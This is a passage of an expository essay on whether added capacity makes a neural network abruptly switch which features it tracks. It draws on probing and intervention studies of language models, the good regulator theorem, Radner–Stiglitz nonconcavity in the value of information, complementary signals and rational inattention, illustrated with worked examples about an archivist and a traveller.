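# Can added model capacity abruptly change which features of the world a system tracks?

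## What counts as tracking a feature, and what counts as abrupt?

A system with limited capacity has to ignore most of the world. This is true of people in a hurry and of neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large but finite set of numbers (parameters) that training adjusts. With more capacity, such a system could track the same properties of the world more accurately, or it could drop them and track others, perhaps all at once at some particular amount of capacity. Economists have studied this question using theorems about scarce attention, and machine-learning researchers have studied it using networks of different sizes.

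A shopper with three seconds to choose a breakfast cereal grabs a familiar box. With ten seconds, the shopper still goes by the box but gets the right flavour and size. With two minutes, the same person may compare sugar content and price per kilo, and leave with a brand they had never noticed before. Anyone who had watched only the three-second and ten-second trips would have expected the shopper to get even better at recognising boxes. AI developers are often in the same position, since they study a model of one size and then have to guess what a larger one will track.

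### Features, tracking and capacity

Here, "feature" always means a property of the world or of the input that a system could represent, such as the date of a letter, the topic of a document, or whether someone is testing the system. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the content of a representation (the property) from its vehicle (the internal activity that stands for it), and criticize the use of "feature" for both. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions in the space of internal activity, and components of circuits among the vehicles called features. The distinction matters when asking about change because a larger network might represent the date in different neurons from a smaller one and still track the same thing.

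Capacity is how much a system can represent or store. One can measure it by width (the number of neurons in a layer), parameter count or bits. These measures don't always change together, because a network can gain parameters by adding layers without getting wider.

Tracking a feature means both carrying information about it internally and using that information to produce outputs. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) spells out this idea in four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature: (1) the state carries information about the feature; (2) the system can exploit that information; (3) exploiting it enables behaviour that copes with the feature robustly, across small changes of circumstance; and (4) the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. "Information" here means mutual information, $I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$, the amount by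 which knowing $Y$ reduces the uncertainty $H$ about $X$. Carrying information is not enough for tracking. Yetman's example is a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about what ink the printing factory had in stock. A person who navigates by the map uses only the information about the streets.

### Three tests, and why they disagree

Researchers usually look for a feature inside a network with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity $h$. The probe has the form $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, with $W$ and $b$ fitted to labelled examples. If it predicts the date of letters it wasn't trained on from $h$, then $h$ contains the date. Researchers can go further with an intervention, in which they change the internal activity that seems to carry the feature and check whether the output changes. In a behavioural test, they instead change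 the feature in the input, keep the rest as fixed as possible, and check whether the output changes with it.

These often disagree, and a probe can mislead in either direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that low accuracy may mean only that the probe is too simple to find the feature. High accuracy may come from the probe rather than the network, because a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. The standard check, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, is a control task that gives words random labels. If the probe learns those too, it was memorising.

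Even when a probe detects information that is present in a network, the network may never use it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a truthfulness probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model with nine billion parameters. They split the model's internal activity into many small components and deleted equal-sized groups of them. Deleting components that the probe and the model shared flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for components that only the probe weighted and 1% for random ones.

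The opposite failure also occurs. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count squares and rectangles. The network keeps a vector for each patch of the picture and one summary vector from which it produces the count. They copied an object's vector from a two-object picture into the run on a one-object picture. In the middle layers this changed the answer from one to two, although a probe could recover the count only poorly from those vectors. In the final layers the probe was over 90% accurate, but the copying had no effect. They tentatively suggest that the network gathers the count from the patch vectors in the middle layers and no longer uses them by the end, even though the count can still be read from them.

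Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, ran something close to all three tests at once on six sizes of the Pythia language models (160 million to 12 billion parameters), at eight training checkpoints each. At every size, probes could read the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest checkpoint, scoring at least 0.99 where guessing scores 0.5. The models' own answers took much longer to reflect the variable, and in the largest model the corresponding score rose from 0.524 to 0.909 over training. Pushing the internal activity along the probe's direction had no more effect than a random push in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, and in four of the other five it moved the answer the wrong way.

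The largest model's answers clearly depended on the variable by the end, so something inside the model was carrying it to the output. The failed edit therefore doesn't show that the models ignored the variable. It was only one kind of edit, a single push at one place along the direction that suited the probe. The tasks were also narrow, and a repeat on two models from another family gave results that were weak by Xun's own rules. The result is still evidence against assuming that a model uses the direction a probe finds.

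The gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses can vary from model to model, which makes comparisons difficult. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), two Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters did fairly well on both probing and intervention, while Qwen3 14B often had the information in readable form but responded only weakly to edits. The models come from different families, so this difference shouldn't be attributed to size. But a study that only probed the three models would have missed it.

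### Why a competent system must track something

The classic argument for why a system would track features at all, rather than get by on reflexes, is the good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". Their proof supports much less, because it would count even a device that copies its input to its output as a model. As John Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Conant and Ashby let the regulator see the system's state directly and count it as a model if its output is a fixed function of that state.

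Wentworth's repair adds a delay. The regulator sees some data $X$, keeps a summary $M$, and only later sees further data $Y$, which determines which problem it has to solve. For example, someone might read the weather forecast at breakfast, take a few notes, and learn at noon whether they will picnic or sail that afternoon. Their notes have to include the wind if sailing is possible, but not if a picnic is the only option.

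The result needs four conditions:

- The regulator decides optimally, in the sense of maximising expected payoff.
- Information arrives in stages, and the regulator has to hold on to the early part.
- Storage is costly, so $M$ contains as little as optimal play allows.
- The later problems are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system call for different actions in at least one of them.

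If two values of $X$ lead to different beliefs about the system's state $S$, some later problem requires different actions, so $M$ must differ between them. If they lead to the same belief, the same actions are optimal, so a minimal $M$ doesn't distinguish them. $M$ therefore encodes exactly the probability distribution $P(S|X)$.

Optimality is a lot to ask of anything real. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, had already derived a model of the environment from competence at a wide range of goals, for agents that act without randomness and see everything. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, drops those assumptions and asks only for low average regret on a specified set of bets. These are selection theorems: results that go from good performance to the internal structure it requires. Regret is the fraction of the best achievable success rate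 that the agent misses, $\delta = 1 - V/V^*$. Each bet is on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. If the event has probability $p$, the margin is $m = |p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$, and an agent that picks the worse side with probability $w$ has regret

$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

If every bet has a margin of at least 0.25, the factor after $w$ is at least two thirds, so an average regret of 2% means the chance of a wrong bet is at most 3%.

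The guarantee bears on tracking because it limits what the agent's memory can merge. Suppose two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, and the agent's memory treats them as one. The agent then bets the same way in both, so whatever it gains on one it loses on the other. Low regret rules out much merging of this kind, provided that enough of the bets have a clear margin, since an agent that tosses a coin on near-even bets loses almost nothing. The guarantee also applies only to the test set. Nayebi says that no theorem of this sort can force an agent to make distinctions that its goals never test. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) gives an extreme case: if every state of the world looks the same to the agent, its best policy doesn't depend on how the world moves between states, and nobody can recover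 those dynamics from its behaviour.

So a competent system must track some features, and its tasks determine which. But these theorems don't cover the case where capacity runs short. Wentworth's regulator can store everything that optimal play requires, and Nayebi's agent performs well enough that it can't be ignoring many distinctions that matter. Neither result shows which distinctions a system loses first when it cannot hold them all, or whether a larger system would keep every distinction that a smaller one keeps.

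### Jumps, kinks and steep changes

People use "abrupt" for at least three shapes of curve. A jump is a change of finite size at a single point. A kink is a sudden change in slope while the quantity stays continuous. A steep change is smooth but happens over a short range. For example, the curve $1/(1+e^{-10(c-6)})$ climbs from under 1% at $c = 5.5$ to over 99% at $c = 6.5$, and a researcher who measured only at 5 and 7 could not tell it from a jump. Real networks come in separate sizes, often a factor of two or more apart, so a measured "jump" means that nobody has yet observed an intermediate value.

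It also matters whether a change is measured against capacity, training time or the amount of data. Grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples, is a change over training time at fixed capacity. Emergent abilities, which larger language models have and smaller ones seem to lack, are changes over capacity, though larger models have often seen more data as well. A result for one of these variables doesn't automatically hold for another. In Xun's experiments, the larger models' answers came to reflect the target variable later in training than the smaller models' did, so comparing sizes at an early checkpoint could make added capacity appear to reduce tracking of that variable.

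An average over training runs can hide abrupt changes in individual runs, because runs that differ only in their seed, the random starting point, can end differently. Suppose that for every seed the network switches from one set of features to another at a single capacity, but the switching points are spread evenly between 5 and 7. At $c = 5.5$ a quarter of the runs have switched, at $c = 6$ half have, and the average rises in a straight line, even though each network has either switched completely or not at all. The results at capacities within this range are bimodal, meaning that they fall into two clusters, with the average between them. Conversely, with only one run per capacity, the effect of a lucky seed can be mistaken for a threshold.

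### Two schemes that cross

Suppose a system can encode documents with a coarse scheme, which tracks only the topic, or a fine scheme, which tracks the date and author but not the topic. With a capacity of $c$ bits, the coarse scheme has a loss (average error) of $6 - c/2$ and the fine scheme has a loss of $9 - c$. The fine scheme has a higher loss at low capacity, but each extra bit reduces its loss by twice as much.

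| Capacity | Coarse loss | Fine loss | Best loss | Best scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | coarse |
| 5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3.5 | coarse |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | either |
| 7 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | fine |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | fine |

The best loss is continuous. It equals 3 at $c = 6$, where the only unusual feature is a kink as the slope changes from $-1/2$ to $-1$. Extra capacity reduces the loss faster after the kink than before it, so the value of capacity is nonconcave. Between $c = 5.9$ and $c = 6.1$, the best loss falls from 3.05 to 2.9, while the system stops tracking the topic altogether and starts tracking two things it had ignored.

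This example illustrates a general result, the maximum theorem, which Claude Berge proved in 1959. Suppose the loss varies continuously with both the scheme and the capacity, and the set of available schemes is compact (roughly, closed and bounded, so that a best one exists) and changes continuously with capacity. Then the best loss is a continuous function of capacity, but the best scheme may not be. For the best schemes, the theorem guarantees only that if a sequence of them approaches a limit as capacity approaches a given value, the limit is among the best schemes at that value. A completely different scheme can therefore tie with the current best one at some capacity and then replace it. If the best scheme is unique at every capacity, it varies continuously, so a jump in the best scheme requires a tie somewhere.

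A smooth loss curve therefore does not show that the tracked features change smoothly. Milgrom and Segal (2002) proved in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* that wherever the best-value curve has a slope, it equals the slope of the curve for the option in use. So a switch between schemes that improve at different rates produces a kink, but schemes that improve at the same rate can swap without one. With a handful of model sizes and noisy losses, even a doubling of the slope is easy to miss.

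The example also makes two assumptions that real networks may not satisfy. First, it assumes that the system always finds the best scheme. If training misses the fine scheme until $c = 7$, the loss drops there from 2.5 to 2, which makes the switch visible in the loss. Second, it assumes that the system must use one scheme for every document. If the system can spend capacity unevenly, with $c$ as the average per document, it can do better by giving some documents the fine scheme at 9 bits, for a loss of 0, and the rest the coarse scheme at 0 bits, for a loss of 6. The average loss is then $6 - 2c/3$, which at $c = 6$ is 2 instead of 3. The share of documents under the fine scheme is $c/9$, so it grows steadily with capacity and there is no abrupt switch.

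## Why can a little information be worth nothing?

The switch between the coarse and the fine scheme depended on two invented loss lines, and it is just as easy to invent lines that never cross. Economists have a more general reason to expect crossings, because the first small amount of information about something is often worth less than the next. In this literature, a signal is any observation whose probabilities depend on the feature in question. The value of information is how much having the signal raises the best achievable expected payoff.

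### A signal that never changes the guess

An archivist has to say whether a letter is genuine or forged. Seven letters in ten are genuine and a correct answer pays 1, so calling every letter genuine earns 0.7 on average. A colleague then offers an opinion that is right with probability $a$, whether the letter is genuine or not. Suppose $a = 0.6$ and the colleague says "forged". By Bayes' rule, the probability that the letter is genuine is still

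$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.61,$$

so the best answer is still "genuine". The opinion carries information about the letter, but it never changes the answer and is therefore worth nothing. Only when $a$ passes 0.7 does it pay to repeat whatever the colleague says, which earns $a$. The best achievable payoff is

$$V(a) = \max(0.7,\, a),$$

which is flat up to 0.7 and then rises one for one. Below 0.7 the archivist isn't tracking forgery even with the colleague in the room, because tracking a feature includes using the information.

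Now suppose that accuracy $a$ reduces the payoff by $k(a - 0.5)$. Above 0.7, each further unit of accuracy adds 1 to the payoff and subtracts $k$, so if $k$ is below 1, an archivist who goes past 0.7 should go all the way to $a = 1$. The best choice is therefore either no information, which earns 0.7, or a perfect signal, which earns $1 - k/2$. These tie at $k = 0.6$, and an accuracy of 0.8 is never best for any $k$. When $k$ falls from 0.61 to 0.59, the archivist goes from ignoring forgery to detecting every case, while the net payoff rises only from 0.7 to 0.705.

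### The Radner–Stiglitz theorem

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that information starts out worthless, or nearly so, in a much wider class of problems. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate the theorem for the finite case that Radner and Stiglitz considered. There are finitely many states $s$ with prior probabilities $\mu_s$, and finitely many signal values $y$. A number $\theta$ indexes how informative the signal is, with $\theta = 0$ meaning that it reveals nothing. Write $q(y|s,\theta)$ for the probability of seeing $y$ in state $s$. The theorem has two conditions:

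1. The signal varies smoothly: $q(y|s,\theta)$ has a derivative in $\theta$ at $\theta = 0$.
2. The optimal action is continuous at zero information: some optimal rule $d(y,\theta)$ approaches a single action $a_0$ as $\theta$ shrinks to zero, and $a_0$ is the same for every $y$.

Under these conditions, the marginal value of information is zero at $\theta = 0$. If the signal has positive value at some higher $\theta$, the value curve must get steeper before that point, so it is nonconcave.

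The argument is short if one also assumes that the actions vary smoothly. The best expected payoff is

$$V(\theta) = \sum_s \mu_s \sum_y q(y|s,\theta)\, u(d(y,\theta), s),$$

where $u$ is the payoff. Raising $\theta$ slightly changes both the actions and the signal probabilities. By the envelope theorem, the change in actions has no first-order effect. What remains at $\theta = 0$ is

$$V'(0) = \sum_s \mu_s\, u(a_0, s) \sum_y \frac{\partial q(y|s,0)}{\partial \theta} = 0.$$

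The inner sum is zero because the probabilities of the signal values sum to one at every $\theta$. Someone who would take the same action after every signal doesn't care which signals become a little more likely. Chade and Schlee then prove the result without assuming that the actions are smooth.

The archivist's curve is an extreme case because part of it is completely flat. For a forecaster who can adjust gradually, the curve rises slowly at first and then steepens. Suppose a quantity is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the forecaster names any number and loses the square of the error. With a signal of accuracy $(1+\theta)/2$, the best forecast is $\theta$ or $-\theta$, depending on the signal, and the expected loss falls from 1 to $1 - \theta^2$. Raising $\theta$ from 0 to 0.1 reduces the expected loss by 0.01, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 reduces it by 0.19.

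Radner and Stiglitz concluded that demand for information jumps as its price changes, that nobody buys a small amount of it, and that people tend to specialise in the information they produce. The archivist's purchases already show the first two. Specialisation is more relevant to which features a system tracks, and a second question for the archivist shows why.

Suppose the archivist must also say whether each letter dates from before or after 1900. Six in ten are from before. A correct date earns 1 point, and a correct answer about forgery now earns 2. Capacity here is the total accuracy above 0.5, $c$, that the archivist can divide between the two questions. Using all of it on the date gains $c - 0.1$ points once $c$ passes 0.1, and using all of it on forgery gains $2(c - 0.2)$ points once $c$ passes 0.2.

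| Accuracy to spend, $c$ | Gain if all on date | Gain if all on forgery | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | date |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | date |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | either |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 | forgery |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | forgery |

Splitting accuracy between the two features is never better than concentrating it on one, because both value curves get steeper as accuracy increases. So at $c = 0.3$ the archivist stops tracking the date altogether and starts tracking forgery. The archivist tracks the date again only when $c$ passes 0.6, because enough capacity then remains after settling forgery to improve on always guessing "before". Added capacity therefore makes the archivist drop one feature for another, and the example needs only two value curves with flat beginnings and different slopes.

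### When the first scrap is valuable

Chade and Schlee also construct cases where the theorem's conclusion fails, including some that involve indifference. If half of all letters are forged, the archivist has no initial reason to prefer either answer, and following an opinion of accuracy $a$ earns $a$ even when $a$ is barely above one half. Even the slightest hint determines the archivist's answer, so the optimal action is not continuous at zero information.

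Rare but conclusive evidence is another exception. Suppose the archivist replaces the colleague with a test for modern ink that never reacts to a genuine letter and catches a share $r$ of forgeries. The archivist now earns $0.7 + 0.3r$, so even a test that catches one forgery in a hundred is worth something. However small $r$ is, a positive result makes the archivist certain that the letter is forged.

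The third exception concerns sampling. If the signal is $\theta s$ plus noise of fixed size, the smoothness condition holds. But averaging $n$ independent measurements of $s$ amounts to observing $\sqrt{n}\,s$ plus noise of fixed size, and if $n$ is treated as continuous, the condition fails because the square root is infinitely steep at zero. Several models in which demand for information is well behaved use this second form. Chade and Schlee think it is reasonable for a consumer learning about a product's quality but less so for a firm learning about demand, and they admit that economists know little about which form to choose. They also show that sampling doesn't guarantee diminishing returns, using a simple quadratic payoff for which the value curve gets steeper throughout. They conclude that the theorem needs strong conditions, but that a general theorem guaranteeing concavity is unlikely.

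*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition on the signal alone that applies whatever the decision. If the expected distance between the beliefs before and after the signal shrinks faster than $\theta$ as $\theta$ goes to zero, the marginal value of information at zero is zero for every payoff function. If it doesn't, then under general assumptions the marginal value at zero is positive for some payoff function. The colleague's opinion fails this condition because a small increase in accuracy moves the archivist's belief by a proportional amount. A slightly accurate opinion is worthless to this archivist only because a prior of 0.7 is far from indifference.

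De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, classify decision-makers by how their best action responds to small changes in belief. Their example is a customer deciding whether to insure against a loss. With their numbers, a customer who puts the chance of loss below about 0.334 buys no insurance, and slightly worse news doesn't change that. They call this customer confident. At the threshold, the customer is undecided between no cover and a substantial amount. Above it, the customer is flexible and adjusts the cover smoothly as the estimated risk changes. They then calculate the marginal value of observing for a short time, both with a continuous noisy measurement and with a count of random events that are more frequent in one state than in the other.

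| Decision-maker | Value of news that shifts belief by $\pm\varepsilon$ | First moments of noisy measurement | First moments of counting events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | zero for small $\varepsilon$ | zero | zero, unless one event can change the action |
| Undecided | proportional to $\varepsilon$ | infinite | positive and finite |
| Flexible | proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ | positive and finite | positive and finite |

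Someone choosing from a finite list of actions can only be confident or undecided, and being undecided requires exact indifference, which is a coincidence. So weak evidence is normally worth nothing to someone choosing from a short list. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition* describes a practical consequence, a minimum scale below which acquiring information makes no sense.

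Suppose the archivist can consult several colleagues, each independently right with probability 0.6. Consulting one or two is worth nothing, because even if both say "forged" the letter is still genuine with probability 0.51. With three colleagues, a unanimous "forged" changes the answer, and the expected gain is 0.02. With five it is 0.04. Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, proved that for finitely many states and actions, the shortfall from the value of perfect information eventually behaves like $c\rho^n/\sqrt{n}$. Here $n$ is the number of draws, $c$ is a constant that depends on the decision, and $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the signal. The value of one more draw therefore falls steadily once $n$ is large enough. At low prices $p$, demand is approximately $\log p / \log \rho$, so each tenfold cut in price adds about the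 same number of draws.

*The Demand for Information* (Keppo, Moscarini and Smith, 2005) derives the whole curve of information's marginal value for two states and continuous sampling. Marginal value starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls as the quantity of information grows. As the price rises, demand suddenly drops to zero. The smallest purchase worth making costs, on average, more than 2.5% of what is at stake.

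Jumps in demand therefore occur when information is scarce. This is only mildly reassuring about larger systems, because how many draws count as "large" depends on the prior and the payoffs, and a system that makes many kinds of decisions could have plenty of information for some and still be below the minimum scale for others.

### It depends on who picks the signal

In the archivist's case, more information meant a more accurate colleague, and the archivist couldn't trade a mediocre opinion on every letter for an excellent one on a few. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) removes that restriction and gets the opposite result.

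Whitmeyer measures the quantity of information by how far it is expected to move beliefs. Let $\mu$ be the prior, $x$ the belief after the signal, and $F$ the distribution of $x$ that a signal produces. The distance $c(x,\mu)$ can be any strictly convex function of $x$ that is zero when $x = \mu$. The amount of information is

$$D(F) = \phi\big(\mathbb{E}_F[c(x,\mu)]\big),$$

where $\phi$ is increasing and convex, with $\phi(0) = 0$. Mutual information is one such measure. Many different signals contain the same amount, so Whitmeyer lets the decision-maker pick the most useful one. Let $W(\eta)$ be the best expected payoff from any signal with an amount of at most $\eta$.

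To prove that $W$ is concave, suppose we have two amounts of information, $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, and the best signal for each, and we toss a fair coin to decide which signal to observe. The coin toss gives the average of the two payoffs, and because $\phi$ is convex, it uses at most the average of the two amounts. The best signal of the average amount must do at least as well as the coin toss, so $W$ at the midpoint is at least the average of $W(\eta_1)$ and $W(\eta_2)$, as concavity requires. It also follows that the first small amount of information has positive marginal value whenever at least two actions are in contention.

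The archivist's original problem shows how much difference this makes. Let $c(x,\mu)$ be the squared distance $(x-\mu)^2$, where $x$ is the probability that the letter is genuine. The best signal leaves the archivist with one of two beliefs, $0.5 + t$ or $0.5 - t$, and the answer is then right with probability $0.5 + t$. Since these beliefs must average to 0.7, their expected squared distance from 0.7 is $t^2 - 0.2^2$. Setting this equal to $\eta$ gives

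$$W(\eta) = 0.5 + \sqrt{0.04 + \eta},$$

which rises from 0.7 with no information to 1 with certainty, at $\eta = 0.21$. The curve is steepest at the start. A colleague of accuracy 0.7 provides an amount of about 0.029, all of it worthless. The best signal of the same amount flags about 12% of the letters, of which roughly three quarters are forged, and it raises the payoff to 0.76.

Whitmeyer then supposes that someone picks the least useful signal that contains at least the required amount of information. With finitely many states and actions, the resulting value is almost never concave. For nearly every prior (strictly, for a dense set of them), it stays at zero until the amount reaches some positive threshold. A finite list of actions divides the possible beliefs into regions, each with its own best action, and an unhelpful signal can move beliefs within one region without changing the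 best action. For example, a signal that always leaves the probability of "genuine" between 0.5 and 1 doesn't change the archivist's decision. The amount of information in such a signal can be as high as 0.06, more than a quarter of what certainty requires. The best signal of that amount would raise the payoff to 0.82.

Radner and Stiglitz noted that the marginal productivity of information depends on how one measures its quantity, but Chade and Schlee prove that relabelling alone can't remove the problem. If one calls $\theta^2$ the quantity, the forecaster's gain of $\theta^2$ becomes a straight line. But a cost of $k\theta$ then becomes $k$ times the square root of the quantity, which is steepest at zero, so small purchases are as unattractive as before. Whitmeyer's result is compatible with this because it relies mainly on changing which signals are on offer, rather than on relabelling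 them.

As with the coarse and fine schemes, the archivist's switch from dates to forgery disappears if the limit $c$ applies only to the average over letters. The archivist can then examine some letters perfectly, and each unit of average accuracy gains 0.8 if used on dates and 1.2 if used on forgery. The archivist therefore checks for forgery from the start and turns to dates only when forgery is settled.

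Demand for information can still jump when its value curve is concave. Whitmeyer notes that with three actions the curve can have a straight stretch. If information has a fixed price per unit and that price equals the slope of the stretch, every amount along it is equally good. A slight drop in price then moves demand from the low end of the stretch to the high end. Under an information budget, the same stretch causes no jump in the amount used.

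A neural network is probably somewhere between the archivist, who is stuck with one colleague, and Whitmeyer's decision-maker, who can choose freely. Training selects what the network extracts from its input, but it may not find the most useful signal for a given capacity, and the network may not be able to use that capacity unevenly.

### Features that are worth more together

Perfect knowledge of a feature can also be worthless if the payoff depends on how that feature combines with another. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and a player earns 1 for correctly guessing whether they match. A player who sees neither coin is right half the time. Seeing one coin adds nothing, because the chance of a match is still one half. Seeing the second coin as well guarantees a correct guess, which raises the expected payoff by 0.5. The two coins are complementary features, meaning they are worth more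 together than the sum of what each is worth alone.

Whether the first bit is worth anything depends on where the capacity limit falls. A player who can look at only one coin per round gains nothing from looking. A player who sees both coins but can write down only one bit can win every round by writing "match" or "no match". A player who gets one look per round on average can look at both coins in half the rounds and at neither in the rest, for a payoff of 0.75. So complementary features make the first bit worthless only for a system that has to take them in one at a time, and can neither combine them before the bottleneck nor save capacity from one round for another.

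The value of information depends on the payoff as well as the features. In another game with the same two coins, the player bets "heads" or "tails", wins 1 if both coins match the bet, loses 1 if neither does, and breaks even if the coins differ. Seeing one coin is now worth 0.5, since the player can bet on whatever it shows. The coins are substitutes in this game, so seeing the second one as well adds nothing. It could change the player's bet only when the coins differ, and then either bet pays zero.

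Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes*, set a stricter standard. Two signals are complements only if each makes the other more valuable in every decision problem, and substitutes only if each makes the other less valuable in every decision problem. They characterise both relations by constructing two auxiliary signals and checking whether one is at least as useful as the other to every decision-maker. The two coins are neither complements nor substitutes by this standard. That seems right for a system with many tasks, where the same two features may reinforce each other in one task and be redundant in another.

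Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) proved in *All Substitution Is Local* that, for a fixed decision and current belief, a first signal never lowers the value of a second if none of the first signal's possible results would change the best action on its own. The proof, which they also formalised in the proof checker Lean, splits the effect on the second signal's value into a non-negative gain and a non-negative loss. The gain measures how far the first signal moves beliefs to places where the second is more useful, and the loss measures how far the first signal already settles the decision. If the first signal can't change the action, the loss is zero.

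Their worked example has three states and a safe action that is best at the outset. The first signal gives a hint about state 1, and the second gives a hint about state 2. With prior probabilities of 1/11, 2/11 and 8/11, the first signal never changes the action, so it is worth nothing. The second is worth 0.068 alone and 0.085 after the first, because learning "probably not state 1" concentrates the remaining doubt on state 2, which the second signal helps resolve. With priors of 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6, the player is torn between betting on state 1 and betting on state 2. Each signal is worth 2.5 alone, but the second is worth only 0.094 after the first. Signals that can change the action don't always reduce each other's value, though. At an intermediate belief where both can change it, the first more than doubles the value of the second, because they bear on different choices.

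The rule also covers the archivist's colleagues. The first opinion is worth nothing because it can't change the answer, and for the same reason it can't reduce the value of the opinions that follow. A worthless first signal is closely related to a pair of complementary features, because in both cases the early information is useful only when combined with what comes later.

Preparing the ground is a poor investment for anyone who looks one step ahead. Liang and Mu (2020), in *Complementary Information and Learning Traps*, study a series of researchers who want to learn an unknown quantity $\omega$. Each takes one measurement, makes the result public and leaves. In their simplest example there are three instruments:

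$$X_1 = 3\omega + b + \varepsilon_1, \qquad X_2 = b + \varepsilon_2, \qquad X_3 = \omega + \varepsilon_3.$$

The first instrument is sensitive but has an unknown bias $b$, the second measures only that bias, and the third is weak but unbiased. The noise terms $\varepsilon$ have variance 1. Each researcher picks the instrument that immediately reduces uncertainty about $\omega$ the most.

If the variance of $b$ is $\sigma_b^2$, the first instrument has a precision of $9/(1+\sigma_b^2)$ about $\omega$, and the third has a precision of 1. The second gives no information about $\omega$ by itself. When $\sigma_b^2$ is above 8, the third is the best single instrument, so the first researcher uses $X_3$. That reading gives no information about the bias, so the next researcher faces the same choice, and everyone uses $X_3$ forever. They would learn $\omega$ much faster by alternating between $X_1$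 and $X_2$. The difference between those two readings is $3\omega$ plus noise of variance 2, while the sum of two readings of $X_3$ is $2\omega$ plus noise of the same variance, so the pair is 2.25 times as precise.

Liang and Mu also show when such traps can't occur. They call a group of signals a complementary set if repeating them forever reveals $\omega$ and no smaller group within it does the same. If the smallest complementary set has as many signals as there are unknowns, researchers can't learn $\omega$ without learning every bias too, and they eventually find the best instruments. This example has two unknowns, but repeating $X_3$ alone reveals $\omega$, so a trap is possible. A funder can get researchers out of it by paying for studies of the bias, or by rewarding them for what they learn over several periods.

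Greater capacity would break it too. A researcher who could take two measurements at once could take two readings of $X_3$, for a precision of 2, or one each of $X_1$ and $X_2$, for a precision of at least 4.5. The researcher would therefore abandon $X_3$, the instrument a one-measurement researcher relies on, and start tracking the bias, which a one-measurement researcher has no reason to track.

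## Which features get attention when attention has a price?

The archivist could only choose whether to take a colleague's opinion, while Whitmeyer's decision-maker could design any signal of a given size. Rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced in papers of 1998 and 2003, also allows any signal but puts a price λ on the information it carries. The payoffs, the prior beliefs and λ together determine how much a system should learn and what it should learn about. In this section, capacity means the mutual information, in bits, between the world and the system's signal about it.

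### A charge on every bit

The decision-maker chooses a signal about the state of the world, sees its result, and then chooses an action. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{payoff}] - \lambda\, I(\text{state};\text{signal}).$$

Here $I$ is again mutual information, and uncertainty is measured by entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of state $k$. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Learning the result of a fair coin toss takes $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, or one bit, so it costs $0.69\lambda$. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay justify the formula by imagining someone who learns through yes-or-no questions, each with the same fixed cost. The expected number of questions is then proportional to the mutual information.

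Their example is a traveller who can take a train, a red bus or a blue bus. The traveller knows the train's payoff. A fast bus has a payoff of 1 and a slow bus has a payoff of 0. Suppose exactly one bus is fast each day, and each is equally likely to be the fast one. The only feature worth tracking is which bus is fast, and the traveller can check this as carefully as seems worthwhile.

Telling apart two cases that lead to the same action costs something and changes nothing, so the best signal amounts to a recommendation of one action. Matějka and McKay prove that the probability of taking action $i$ in state $s$ is then

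$$P(i \mid s) = \frac{p_i\, e^{v_i(s)/\lambda}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{v_j(s)/\lambda}},$$

where $v_i(s)$ is the payoff of action $i$ in state $s$, and $p_i$ is how often the decision-maker takes action $i$ overall. Without the $p_i$ this is the logit rule, a standard formula in economics for choices that contain errors. If the train isn't running, each bus has $p_i = 0.5$, and the traveller catches the fast one with probability $e^{1/\lambda}/(1+e^{1/\lambda})$. That is 0.73 at a price of 1 per nat and 0.92 at a price of 0.4. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as dividing the price by ten, so someone who pays for information pays more attention when more is at stake.

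The $p_i$ are themselves part of the solution. Substituting the rule back into the objective leaves a much smaller problem, which is to choose the $p_i$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda \ln \sum_i p_i\, e^{v_i(s)/\lambda}\Big].$$

This covers every way of gathering information, including strategies that look at one feature and then use the result to decide whether to look at another.

### Options that never come up

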